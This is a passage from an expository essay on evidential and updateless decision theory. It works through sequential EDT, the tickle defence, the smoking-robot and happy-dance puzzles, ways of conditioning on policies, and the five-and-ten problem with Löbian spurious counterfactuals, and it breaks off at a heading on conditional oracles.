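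Conditioning on a policy can even introduce a mistake that an ordinary evidential agent would not make. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) found such a case in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, which extends EDT to agents that act repeatedly. At each step the agent performs an act a and receives a percept e with utility u(e), and it tries to maximize its total utility over a fixed lifetime. Its model p assigns probabilities to percepts and, because the agent is part of the world it models, to its own acts. Every act must have a probability above zero. A hidden state, such as a disease, may influence both percepts and acts.

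Let h be the history of acts and percepts so far. The sequential action-evidential value of a policy π is

V(h, a) = Σ p(e | h, a) × (u(e) + V(h, a, e))

where the sum runs over the possible percepts, and after each percept the agent continues with whatever act π assigns. The sequential policy-evidential value changes only the condition:

V(h, a) = Σ p(e | h, a, future acts follow π) × (u(e) + V(h, a, e))

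In the first theory, the agent treats its next act as evidence about what it will see next, and in the second it also treats all its later acts as evidence. Everitt and colleagues describe the contrast as one between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". Both theories also require π to be time consistent, meaning that after every history, it must assign the act that is best by the agent's values at that point.

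Both formulas condition on the history h, so both theories are updateful about the past. Once the XOR letter is part of the history, an agent following either theory pays.

The theories lead to different choices in an example about toxoplasma, a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents are infected, which lowers their utility by 10, and stroking a kitten raises utility by 1. An agent may first see a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee worth 4 units of utility. Among agents that skip the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten and stroke it 20% of the time, while infected ones meet one 20% of the time and stroke it 80% of the time. Stroking the kitten is such bad news that an agent following either theory won't do it, so the choice is between seeing the doctor and skipping both the doctor and the kitten.

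Consider the action-evidential agent first. Skipping the doctor isn't evidence of infection either way. There is then a 40% chance of meeting no kitten, in which case the agent is certainly infected. With a 60% chance it meets a kitten and leaves it alone, and then the chance of infection is only 1 in 21:

0.4 × −10 + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

The doctor costs 4, so the agent goes.

The policy-evidential agent also takes into account, before it has met anything, that it is going to leave any kitten alone. This is evidence of health, and it lowers the chance of meeting no kitten from 40% to 10/31, or about 32%:

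(10/31) × −10 + (21/31) × (−10/21) ≈ −3.5

The agent now stays at home. But if every agent reasons this way, half of them still have the parasite, so the agents lose 5 on average, which is more than the 4 the doctor charges.

The exact figure depends on a detail of the set-up. In the model, an agent that meets no kitten still performs a second act, which has no effect but is the "don't stroke" act half the time, and the policy-evidential formula counts this as evidence. Without that second act, the same formula would give skipping the doctor a value of about −5.1 and the agent would go to the doctor, because an infected agent that meets no kitten automatically does what its policy says. The whole-policy rule doesn't depend on this detail. If 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones have a policy of leaving kittens alone, an agent with that policy has a 20% chance of being infected.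 Skipping the doctor then has a value of only −2, so the updateless agent prefers to stay at home by an even larger margin.

Everitt and colleagues programmed both theories and a sequential causal theory, and compared them on five problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes both |
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
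| Newcomb with looking | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't care about looking, takes both |
| Kitten, no doctor available | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Strokes it |
| Kitten, doctor available | Sees the doctor, leaves it alone | Skips the doctor, leaves it alone | Sees the doctor, strokes it |

The causal theory has only one version, because intervening on a future act provides no evidence about the present. In the contract problem, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The evidential agents would take one box anyway. The causal agent signs because signing raises its expected winnings from $501,000 to $700,000.

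### Newcomb with looking

In Newcomb with looking, the agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the main plans have these values:

| Plan | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 |
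| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 |

The action-evidential agent doesn't want to look, because its choice afterwards would no longer be evidence about the contents. Looking and then taking one box has the same policy-evidential value as not looking. But that plan isn't time consistent, because the agent would take both boxes once it had seen the contents, as in transparent Newcomb. Knowing this, the policy-evidential agent doesn't look either. It resembles the agent in Schwarz's exercise that paid to stop the predictor from revealing the contents.

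Isaacs and Levinstein find this kind of avoidance less foolish than John's payment for red lights. An agent that avoids looking protects itself from making a later choice that it now disapproves of, while John has no later choice that depends on the light.

Under the whole-policy rule, the agent can either look or not look and then take one box, since both plans are worth $990,000 and it will keep to whichever one it adopts. Everitt and colleagues call this the winning move, and none of the three theories in their table produces it. To be updateless, an agent that conditions on its whole future policy must therefore also stop re-evaluating that policy after each observation.

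That re-evaluation did help rule out plans adopted only because they are evidence about unrelated facts. Everitt and colleagues ask whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain seem unlikely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. They answer that the plan would fail the test of time consistency, because once it rained the agent would have something better to do. An updateless agent doesn't apply that test, so it avoids such plans only if its prior treats the policy as independent of the weather.

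### The tickle defence

Eells's refinement of EDT lets the agent smoke by assuming that it knows its own beliefs and desires. The smoking gene can influence a deliberate choice only through those beliefs and desires. The agent will notice its desire to smoke, which philosophers call the "tickle". Once it has conditioned on that desire, smoking gives it no further evidence about the gene.

Jeffrey's alternative was ratification, under which an agent should choose an act only if the act still looks best assuming the agent has decided to perform it. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that critics think both attempts to reconcile the evidential and causal theories failed. But Khan builds on Huttegger's newer account of deliberation, which does bring the two theories' recommendations together.

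Neither defence helps an updateful agent with the XOR letter. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent pays even if it knows its own mind perfectly and already knows that it will pay. Isaacs and Levinstein make a similar point about John, whose confidence depends on his actual choice, not on any feeling that precedes it. They think a ratification requirement would probably change his answer, but they reject such requirements, partly because these rule out every option in some problems.

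It isn't obvious how to apply the tickle defence to policies, because a tickle is an observation and an updateless agent doesn't condition on observations. But the agent's policy can still specify one action for when it feels a craving and another for when it doesn't. If the gene affects only whether the agent feels a craving, and not which policy it chooses, then the policy is no evidence about the gene. The best policy is then to smoke when it feels a craving, and the agent can choose this policy without conditioning on the craving.

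The defence fails if the common cause influences the policy itself. Suppose careful owners tend to have a policy of paying when they get the letter, and owners can easily tell whether they are careful. An updateful owner would condition on whether they are careful, and the remaining correlation between paying and termites would come only from the letter. An updateless owner conditions on neither their carefulness nor the letter. This removes the correlation that comes from the letter, but the owner's policy is still evidence of how careful they are, and therefore of whether they have termites.

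The owner could avoid both by fixing the prior after noticing how careful they are but before the letter arrives. The chance of termites would then be the same under either policy, and the owner would refuse to pay. But the owner must then judge which facts to learn before choosing a policy, as in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi.

Too much self-knowledge causes a different problem. An agent might already know its policy and depart from it only through rare random slips. The slips have nothing to do with the gene, so smoking is no longer evidence of cancer. But in Newcomb's problem, taking one box is then evidence of a full box only if the predictor can foresee the slips. If it can't, the agent takes both boxes.

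### Robots that don't know what they like

Many people who work on these problems think the smoking case is badly posed. If the agents in it follow EDT, none of them smoke, so there is no correlation between smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski agrees with the criticism but tries to repair the example, looking for a case where even an updateless evidential agent goes wrong. (A steelman is the strongest version of an argument.) Demski had considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument against EDT until it became clear that an updateless evidential agent refuses to pay.

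A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but not which kind they are. One part of a robot holds its beliefs, and a separate part uses those beliefs and its utility function to compare acts. The first part can't observe the second, so a robot has no "tickle" that would reveal its tastes before it acts, and can learn about them only from what it does.

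Suppose every robot occasionally smokes by accident, so that smoking never has probability zero. If no robot smokes on purpose, smoking is no evidence that the hunter is coming. A smoke-lover then values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. But if all smoke-lovers smoke and other robots almost never do, smoking is almost conclusive evidence that the hunter is coming. A smoke-lover then values smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, so it abstains.

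The only stable result lies in between. One reader worked out that with equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others do by accident, so if accidents happen 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5% of the time. At that rate, a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, against about 50% for one that abstains, and this difference exactly offsets the pleasure of smoking. Almost every smoke-lover therefore gives up 10 units of utility and the hunter destroys it anyway, whereas a smoke-lover that follows causal decision theory smokes.

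Demski argues that becoming updateless doesn't help the robot, because it has made no observations to set aside. One reader suggested letting the robot adopt a program that consults its utility function at the last moment, so that its tastes would be an input, as the craving was. But a robot that dislikes smoking, judging by its own values, would rather write that dislike into the program than adopt one that might smoke. That choice would be evidence of its tastes, so the same problem would arise again.

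Johannes Treutlein replied with a reversed version that counts against causal decision theory. Smoke-lovers no longer mind being destroyed, but smoking makes them terribly ill afterwards. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter is about to destroy and −90 to one that survives. The others value it at −100 either way. Abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers ever choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will come and it will gain 10. This reasoning is correct, so it smokes and gains 10. A causal smoke-lover keeps the chance of being a smoke-lover at one half and values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × −90 = −40, so it abstains and misses the benefit.

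Treutlein traces both puzzles to an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover allows that it might not be one, but still evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. If it instead used the utilities it would have in each case, both kinds of robot would do the same calculation and make the same choice, so their choice would be no evidence of their tastes. In Demski's version, smoking would be worth 0.5 × −90 + 0.5 × −1 = −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot would smoke. That does look like a useful, more ignorant standpoint, although the robots that dislike smoking lose 1 by adopting it.

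Another reader defended the causal answer to Treutlein's version by retelling it as a fable. A magic sword guides good people to heroic deeds, which they value at 10, and curses evil people with lifelong itching, which they value at −100. People don't know which kind they are. A causal agent that thinks most people are evil leaves the sword alone, and the reader finds this plainly sensible. A good person might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding the sword and take that as a sign of being good, but they would be using information the problem doesn't provide.

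The fable is less favourable to the causal agent than it seems. An evil person values the heroic deeds at zero, so they never have a reason to pick up the sword. If people choose by calculating, deciding to take it is therefore proof of being good, and a good person who ignores that proof loses 10. The same thing can happen without magic. A football fan might never remember which team is their favourite but nearly always buy the right team's mug on impulse. An evidential fan buys a mug because whichever one they choose is probably right, while a causal fan buys none because they think each of the several mugs is more likely to be wrong than right.

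## Conditioning on a response to a single observation

Under the single-response rule, the agent conditions on "my policy gives a at o". In the examples so far, we assumed that the prior assigns this statement a probability. But if the prior covers only what the agent sees, what it does and how well things go, it contains no such statement, and the rule is undefined until we say how to condition on one.

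*The Happy Dance Problem*, a post by Demski, shows the difficulty in a case with no predictor. An agent has an even chance of getting some money. If it gets the money, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. Its prior is:

| World | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | 0 |
| Money, and it dances | 0.4 | 900 |
| Money, and it doesn't dance | 0.1 | 1,000 |

An event is a set of worlds. "The agent dances if it gets the money" is true in the second world and false in the third, but nothing makes it true or false in the first, because the agent doesn't get the money there and the model doesn't specify what it would have done if it had.

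Logicians often count an "if" statement as true whenever the "if" part is false. On this reading, called material implication, the statement is false only in the world where the agent gets the money and doesn't dance. That does make it an event, so the agent can condition on it:

E[u | money implies dancing] = (0.4 × 900) / 0.9 = 400

E[u | money implies not dancing] = (0.1 × 1,000) / 0.6 ≈ 167

So the agent dances, although dancing gains it nothing. The second statement rules out most of the worlds with money in them only because the agent expected to dance.

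One reader objected that the prior is unrealistic, since a good updateless agent would never dance and should know that. Demski replied that better self-knowledge wouldn't necessarily help. If the agent is 99% sure that it would dance, the expected value is $448 for dancing and $10 for not dancing, so it dances and its prior was about right. If it is 99% sure that it wouldn't dance, not dancing has a much higher expected value, so it doesn't dance and that prior is about right too. We could tell the agent to pick the better of the two priors, but it would then have to compare what would happen under each, which takes more than a single probability distribution.

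### Changing the prior as little as possible

Garrabrant (2017), in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, the post that Demski was following up, looks for a new distribution q that makes the agent certain to do a when it sees o but otherwise stays as close as possible to the prior p. He measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

In Dai's urn example, the agent's score was the logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened. D(p‖q) is how many points someone who believes p expects to lose by reporting q instead. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. Swapping p and q generally changes the answer, so there is more than one way to stay close to the prior. Garrabrant considers three:

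1. Minimise D(q‖p), with q(a | o) = 1.
2. Minimise D(p‖q), with q(a | o) = x, and let x approach 1.
3. Minimise D(p‖q), with q(o and not a) = x, and let x approach 0.

The last two need a limit because D(p‖q) is infinite when q assigns zero probability to a world that has positive probability under p. All three agree with ordinary conditioning when the agent conditions on an ordinary event.

His example has two equally likely observations and, independently, two equally likely actions. Suppose the agent does a₁ if it sees o₁:

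| World | Prior | Methods 1 and 3 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁, a₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| o₁, a₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| o₂, a₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| o₂, a₂ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Total for o₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Methods 1 and 3 amount to conditioning on the material implication. They delete one world and scale up the probabilities of the rest, which makes o₁ less likely. Method 2, here called the conditional reading, moves the deleted world's probability to the other world with the same observation. Garrabrant prefers this method because the agent's choice of response to o₁ shouldn't affect whether it sees o₁.

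The direction of the divergence matters because it determines which distribution supplies the weights. Each divergence adds a term for the observations to a term for the actions given each observation, weighted by the probability of that observation. D(q‖p) uses q(o) as the weight, so making o less likely under q can reduce the total. In the example, the divergence is 0.35 if the probability of o₁ stays at 1/2 and 0.29 if it falls to 1/3. D(p‖q) uses p(o), which is fixed, so changing the probability of the observation only adds to the total.

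The same choice arises in a puzzle that Bas van Fraassen published in 1981. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, is lost and equally likely to be in any of four quadrants, two red and two blue. A radio message tells her that if she is in red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Second Company's quadrant. Minimising D(q‖p) lowers her confidence that she is in red territory from 50% to about 47%, though the message seems to have no bearing on that. Minimising D(p‖q) leaves it at 50%.

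Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, defend D(p‖q) as the right measure for messages like Judy's. But they think that someone who learns for certain that A guarantees B should condition on the material implication and become less confident of A, because this rules out some of the ways A could be true. Garrabrant's limit leaves the probability of A unchanged. The two views need not conflict, because an agent considering a response is working out what to expect if it responds that way, and hasn't received any message.

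### Back to updateful EDT

The conditional reading gets the happy dance right, valuing dancing at $450 and not dancing at $500. But it does so at the price of everything that made the single-response rule different. The chance of o stays at p(o), worlds without o keep their old probabilities, and within o the agent conditions on a. So the expected utility under q is

p(o) × E[u | o, a] + p(not o) × E[u | not o]

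The second term doesn't contain a, so it is the same for every act. The first term is the updateful value of the act multiplied by a positive constant. An agent that uses this reading for a single instance of itself therefore ranks its acts as updateful EDT does.

Garrabrant noticed part of this problem. An agent that conditions this way thinks it can never change the probability of its own observation, which is bad in transparent Newcomb, where leaving the small box is what makes a full one likely. The formula has a second consequence. The agent also thinks its response has no bearing on how well things go when it doesn't see o, and counterfactual mugging depends entirely on that. Take the version with $10 and $100, and suppose the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that it would pay or refuse. The world where the predictor may reward it is then worth $50 on average, whichever response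 it considers:

Pay: 0.5 × −10 + 0.5 × 50 = 20

Refuse: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

It refuses, with the same $10 advantage for refusing that an updateful agent sees, halved by the chance of heads.

### Three ways to read the termite letter

XOR blackmail separates both readings from conditioning on how the owner is disposed to respond. Let half of all owners be disposed to pay and half to refuse, independently of whether they have termites:

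| Termites | Disposition | Letter | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pay | No | 0.005 | −1,000,000 |
| Yes | Refuse | Yes | 0.005 | −1,000,000 |
| No | Pay | Yes | 0.495 | −1,000 |
| No | Refuse | No | 0.495 | 0 |

The last column of the next table gives the chance of termites that goes with each response:

| The owner conditions on | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Chance of termites (pay, refuse) |
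|---|---|---|---|
| Material implication | −5,523 | −19,802 | 0.5%, 2.0% |
| Conditional reading | −5,500 | −505,000 | 0.5%, 50.5% |
| Disposition | −10,990 | −10,000 | 1%, 1% |

The material implication "if the letter comes, I pay" is true of every owner who gets no letter, including those with sound houses who would have refused. It rules out only the refusers with termites. "If the letter comes, I refuse" rules out all the payers with sound houses, who make up nearly half of the total probability, so conditioning on it nearly doubles the probability of termites. Paying still has the higher expected utility without the even split. If only one owner in ten would pay, the expected utility is −$1,109 for paying and −$11,099 for refusing.

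The conditional reading does even worse. It fixes the chance of a letter at one half, so an owner who considers refusing assigns a probability of one half to having termites and getting the letter. Only conditioning on the disposition keeps the chance of termites at 1% for both responses, and the owner refuses only in that case.

Changing the formula wouldn't fix the smaller model, because two different problems can have the same probabilities and utilities in it. In the first, a version of the happy dance problem, a fair coin decides who gets the money, and 80% of agents are disposed to dance. In the second, half are disposed to dance, and a predictor gives money to 80% of them and 20% of the others. In both, 40% of agents get money and dance, 10% get money and don't dance, and 50% get nothing, just as in Demski's table. With the coin, the policy of dancing is worth $450 and the policy of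 not dancing is worth $500. With the predictor, they are worth $720 and $200. Any rule that uses only the probabilities and utilities in that table must recommend the same response in both problems, so it must be wrong in one of them. Demski likewise says that the distribution contains too little information to distinguish the happy dance from transparent Newcomb.

### Conditioning on every instance

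Garrabrant suggests a fix that keeps the conditional reading. In transparent Newcomb with a simulating predictor, there are two instances of the agent, one in front of the real boxes and one in the simulation. If the agent conditions on the responses of both instances together, the simulated agent's choice can change what the real agent is likely to see. Conditional on both instances leaving the small box when they see that the large box is full, the predictor fills the real large box.

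The repair also works for the termite letter if the predictor makes its forecast by showing the letter to a simulated owner. The simulated owner always sees a letter, so we can condition on its response in the ordinary way. If the simulated owner pays, the real letter arrives only when there are no termites, and the real owner pays too, for a value of −$10,990. If both refuse, the value is −$10,000. Conditioning on dispositions gives the same values.

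Garrabrant finds the repair unsatisfying because the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are. An owner who overlooks the simulation still pays. A commenter on Demski's post, discussing a causal version, called the step that identifies which parts of the world the agent controls "magical", and noted that if it identifies nothing inside the predictor, the agent will probably take both boxes even in the original Newcomb's problem. Demski agreed that the conditional reading can work with such a step.

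Some predictors don't contain a copy of the agent. A predictor that relies on a questionnaire, or on what similar people did, may still be right 80% of the time. Its forecast is evidence about the agent's response but not an instance of it, so a method that only sorts things into instances and non-instances cannot represent a correlation of that strength.

### Adding the policy to the model

Demski's post then outlines a solution, due mainly to Garrabrant, that lets the model include facts about what the agent's code would do on each input. In the happy dance problem, "the agent would dance if it got the money" is then either true or false even in a world where the agent gets nothing. The model requires only that the agent dances if the statement is true and the money arrives. Such statements can be independent of the money, as with the coin, or correlated with it, as with the predictor.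 Conditioning on them gives the right answer in both cases.

In a comment, Dai asked why this needed new notation. He would have written S("M") = "H", meaning that the agent's program S returns H on input M. His 2009 proposal had already assumed that an agent could condition on such statements, and Demski and colleagues' single-response formula relies on the same assumption.

Eva and colleagues make a similar addition in a case where conditioning on a material implication gives an absurd result. Sarah hears from her sister that if it rains tomorrow, they can't have drinks at their usual hotel. Conditioning on the material implication makes her less confident that it will rain. But she has also learned that something, perhaps a wedding party, would keep them from drinking indoors. If the model includes that fact and treats it as independent of the weather, conditioning on both the fact and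 the implication leaves the chance of rain unchanged. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, argue that ordinary conditioning can also handle Judy Benjamin's message. *Updating Probabilities* describes their method, which uses a larger space of possibilities and leaves her 50% confident that she is in red territory.

An agent with a policy variable still has to avoid conditioning on its observation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) draws causal diagrams in which the rule behind a decision is a separate variable from the decision itself. It argues that to act as it would have committed to act, an agent must both choose the rule and stop conditioning on what it sees. In the termite case, for example, an owner who considers dispositions but first conditions on the letter still pays.

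Using a policy variable requires someone to supply its probabilities. Demski calls it "just cheating" to write down the chance of everything given each policy, because anyone who can do that already knows how to condition on a policy. Dai answers that the correlation should come from the part of the predictor that analyses the agent's code, which a good theory of logical uncertainty would link to the code's actual output. A theory that did this would explain the correlation, but the agent would still need to know how the predictor works. Even with complete records of who got money and who danced, it couldn't tell whether a coin or a predictor was responsible.

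In *Coherent Care*, Demski defends updateless decision theory but counts its need for a prior as "a real cost". An updateful evidential agent can choose using only the beliefs it has when it acts. For the termite owner, those are beliefs about people who have received the letter. An updateless owner also needs to know how common termites are among payers and refusers who never receive the letter.

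## Policies the agent is certain not to adopt

A policy variable gives the agent something to condition on, but under the whole-policy rule each policy must also have a positive probability. Written out, the rule's formula is

E[u | my policy is π] = (Σ p(w and my policy is π) × u(w)) / p(my policy is π)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w. If the agent is certain that it won't adopt π, every term in the sum is zero, and so is the number it divides by. The result is 0/0, which is undefined.

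Our assumption so far that the prior gives every policy a positive probability is hard to justify for an agent that is a program and knows its own source code. If the program is deterministic, the agent will follow exactly one policy. Once it has worked out which, it gives that policy probability 1 and every other policy probability 0, so it can evaluate only the policy it already expects to follow.

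### Five dollars or ten

The standard example has no predictor and nothing to observe, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. An agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. Then

E[u | takes the $5] = 5

E[u | takes the $10] = 0/0

What the agent does next depends on how its program handles acts with probability zero. If the program skips them, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, taking the $5 is the only act left, so the agent takes it and its certainty turns out to be correct. If it had been certain of taking the $10, it would have taken the $10 instead. Under this convention, an agent that is certain it will perform an act performs that act.

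Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) attributes the problem to a circular calculation. To calculate conditional expected utilities exactly, an evidential agent has to consider every possible world, and each contains a copy of the agent doing the same calculation. The calculation never ends unless something selects a consistent solution, and "I take the $5" can be as consistent as "I take the $10".

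A causal agent avoids the loop. It evaluates each act by supposing that something outside its program sets the act, so it can ignore what the copy would calculate, and it takes the $10. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) counts this as an important argument for the causal theory that he had left out of an earlier post defending EDT. But Taylor points out that the causal agent also has a problem. If a deterministic agent always takes the $10, a world where it takes the $5 is one where a law of physics fails, and that failure could have consequences that matter more than the money.

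### A proof that the ten is worthless

*Embedded Agency* describes a version of the problem that uses proofs instead of probabilities. The agent's program looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one, and the $10 if it finds none in the time allowed. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the $10 bill is worth more.

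The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. Let P be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", and suppose that a proof of P exists. The agent eventually finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, read as a material implication, because the agent doesn't take the $10. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent's formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and the agent takes the $5.

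Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because the program takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. If the agent instead acts on the first proof it finds about what both bills lead to, its choice depends on the order in which it searches. *Spurious Counterfactuals*, an Alignment Forum entry, uses the term for low evaluations of an act when an agent can prove those evaluations only because they are self-fulfilling. More thinking doesn't help the agent here, because it goes wrong only if it thinks for long enough.

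### When a small probability is not enough

A little doubt about what it will do is enough for the agent if it already knows that it will get whichever bill it takes. As Taylor notes, any positive probability of taking the $10 then makes its conditional estimates perfect. But an agent can obey the laws of probability without knowing that it will get the bill it takes, so a little doubt is not always enough.

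Suppose the agent gives itself one chance in a million of taking the $10. Its overall expected utility has to satisfy

E[u] = 0.999999 × 5 + 0.000001 × E[u | takes the $10]

If the agent values taking the $10 at −$1,000 instead of $10, its overall expected utility falls by about a tenth of a cent. The laws of probability allow either value. With the lower value, the agent takes the $5, as it expected to, and sees nothing that contradicts its beliefs. If it faced the choice every day, it would take the $10 about once in 2,700 years.

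Philosophers often argue that an agent's beliefs are faulty by constructing a Dutch book, a set of bets the agent would accept but that together guarantee a loss. A bet about what happens if the agent takes the $10 is cancelled whenever it takes the $5. So nobody can make a Dutch book from beliefs that are all conditional on something that never happens, as Demski notes in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018). Demski had proposed that nobody should be able to systematically correct an agent's estimates of what its acts lead to, but this requirement doesn't constrain estimates for acts the agent never performs. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* likewise warns that conditional estimates may be nonsense for an act the agent almost certainly won't take.

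An accurate estimate can also lead the agent to choose badly, as it did for the agent that took $1 because only a cosmic ray would make it take $100. In five-and-ten, suppose that cosmic rays make the agent take the $10 one time in a million, and that it then needs repairs costing $20. Conditional on taking the $10, the agent ends up with −$10, so it takes the $5 unless rays hit it, and experience will only confirm its probabilities.

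Soares and Fallenstein, who described an earlier case of this kind, conclude that the main problem is what the agent learns by conditioning on an act, rather than the division by zero. Conditioning also gives the agent information about what could have made it perform the act, which they consider irrelevant to what would happen if it did. But in Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent takes one box because doing so is evidence about what kind of agent it is. A remedy therefore has to exclude the evidence an act gives about cosmic rays while keeping the evidence it gives about the predictor's prediction.

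### Why policies are worse than acts

With |A| possible acts and |O| possible observations, there are |A| to the power |O| policies. Their probabilities add to 1, so with two acts and 20 observations the average policy has a probability of about one in a million, the same as for the $10 bill above. With two acts and 300 observations, there are more than 10⁹⁰ policies. The agent could be badly wrong about almost any one of them and still have coherent beliefs.

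With infinitely many possible observations, a fully specified policy typically has a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of its response to each observation, independently of the others. Its most likely policy then has a probability of about 1 in 38,000 if there are 100 observations, and zero if there are infinitely many. A prior over computer programs can give every computable policy a positive probability, because the programs can form a single numbered list. But an agent that works out which program it is will again rule out every policy but one.

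We could try to evaluate an infinite policy by conditioning on its first n responses and letting n grow, but the conditional expected utility may not converge. A standard theorem guarantees convergence for all policies except a set with total probability zero. When every individual policy has probability zero, the one the agent wants to evaluate may belong to that set.

The single-response rule is much less vulnerable. "My policy gives a at o" is true of every policy with that response, so its probability is their combined probability, which can be large even if each complete policy has probability zero. With two acts and 20 observations, the agent needs only 40 such statements to have positive probability, instead of about a million complete policies. But the rule still fails if the agent is certain of its response to o, for example because it has worked out that it would refuse to pay the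 counterfactual mugger.

### Acting at random

One remedy is exploration, which means occasionally performing an act at random. Suppose the agent picks one of the two bills at random 2% of the time, so that it takes the $10 at random 1% of the time. Cosmic rays still make it take the $10 one time in a million. Nearly all the cases where it takes the $10 are now random choices, and

E[u | takes the $10] ≈ 10 − 20 × 0.0001 = 9.998

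The agent therefore changes its habit and takes the $10. Exploration gives the agent experience of taking the $10 and weakens the misleading correlation between that act and cosmic rays.

Unfortunately, it can dilute useful correlations as well, as with the agent that knew its own policy and departed from it only through random slips. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts such an agent's habit perfectly but can't foresee its deviations, the values are:

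| The agent's habit | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each row, so the agent settles into that habit. Whenever it then takes one box at random, it finds the box empty, so one-boxing looks worthless. But if the agent had made a habit of one-boxing, it would nearly always have found a million dollars in the box.

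An agent that is unsure of its habit does better. If it thinks the two habits are equally likely and deviates from its habit 1% of the time, taking one box is strong evidence of a one-boxing habit, and the expected utilities are the same as with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The agent takes one box as long as it gives the one-boxing habit a probability above about one in 100,000. But if it has watched itself take both boxes for long enough, that probability will fall below this threshold.

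Exploring single acts causes the same trouble in counterfactual mugging. If an agent habitually refuses to pay but randomly pays once on heads, it loses $10. It would have received nothing on tails, because the predictor looked only at its habit. Paying therefore seems to be worth −$5 under the prior, not $45.

To explore policies properly, the agent must draw a complete policy at random before the predictor makes its forecast, and the predictor must be able to find out which one it drew, so that the correlation is preserved. But with 20 observations and two acts there are about a million policies, so an agent that explores 1% of the time will draw any particular policy only about once in 100 million attempts. Exploration of either kind is also dangerous, because the agent will sometimes try things that destroy it.

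### Stipulating the missing probabilities

We could instead require the agent to give every act a positive probability, without making it perform any act at random. Everitt and colleagues do this in their model. But then an agent that can prove what it will do has to doubt its own proof, and Soares and Fallenstein find this way of inducing uncertainty unsatisfactory. The requirement also allows all the bad estimates described above. An agent can meet it for any finite set of policies, but not for every infinite set, because no distribution can give a positive probability to each of uncountably many policies.

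Another option, which the philosopher Karl Popper developed, is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. The axioms then include the product rule

p(X and Y) = p(X | Y) × p(Y)

The probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the $10 bill can now be 1, even if the agent is certain that it won't take the bill. But when p(Y) is zero, the product rule only requires that zero equal p(X | Y) times zero, which holds for any value of p(X | Y). So the conditional probability of getting $10 could also be 0, in which case the agent takes the $5. This remedy works for infinite policies as well as acts, since it doesn't need any policy to have a positive probability. But someone still has to supply sensible conditional probabilities for all the policies the agent is sure not to adopt.

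Readers discussed a related idea under Christiano's later post *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*. One objected that a causal agent can form an opinion about acts that never happen, while an evidential agent can't. Another thought that such acts shouldn't matter, since probability theory normally ignores events with probability zero. But the agent has to evaluate an act to decide against it. A commenter then suggested adding random noise to the agent's acts and letting the noise shrink to zero, and thought the result probably wouldn't depend on how this was done.

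Even in five-and-ten, the result depends on how quickly the possible causes of an action become rare relative to each other. Suppose the agent might take the $10 because its hand slips, which costs nothing, or because of cosmic rays, which lead to $20 of repairs. If both are equally likely, taking the $10 is worth $0 on average, however rare both become. If the rays become rare much faster than the slips, its value approaches $10, and if the slips become rare much faster, it approaches −$10. The agent takes the $10 over the $5 only if, in the limit, rays cause less than a quarter of the cases in which it takes the $10.

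### Conditional oracles

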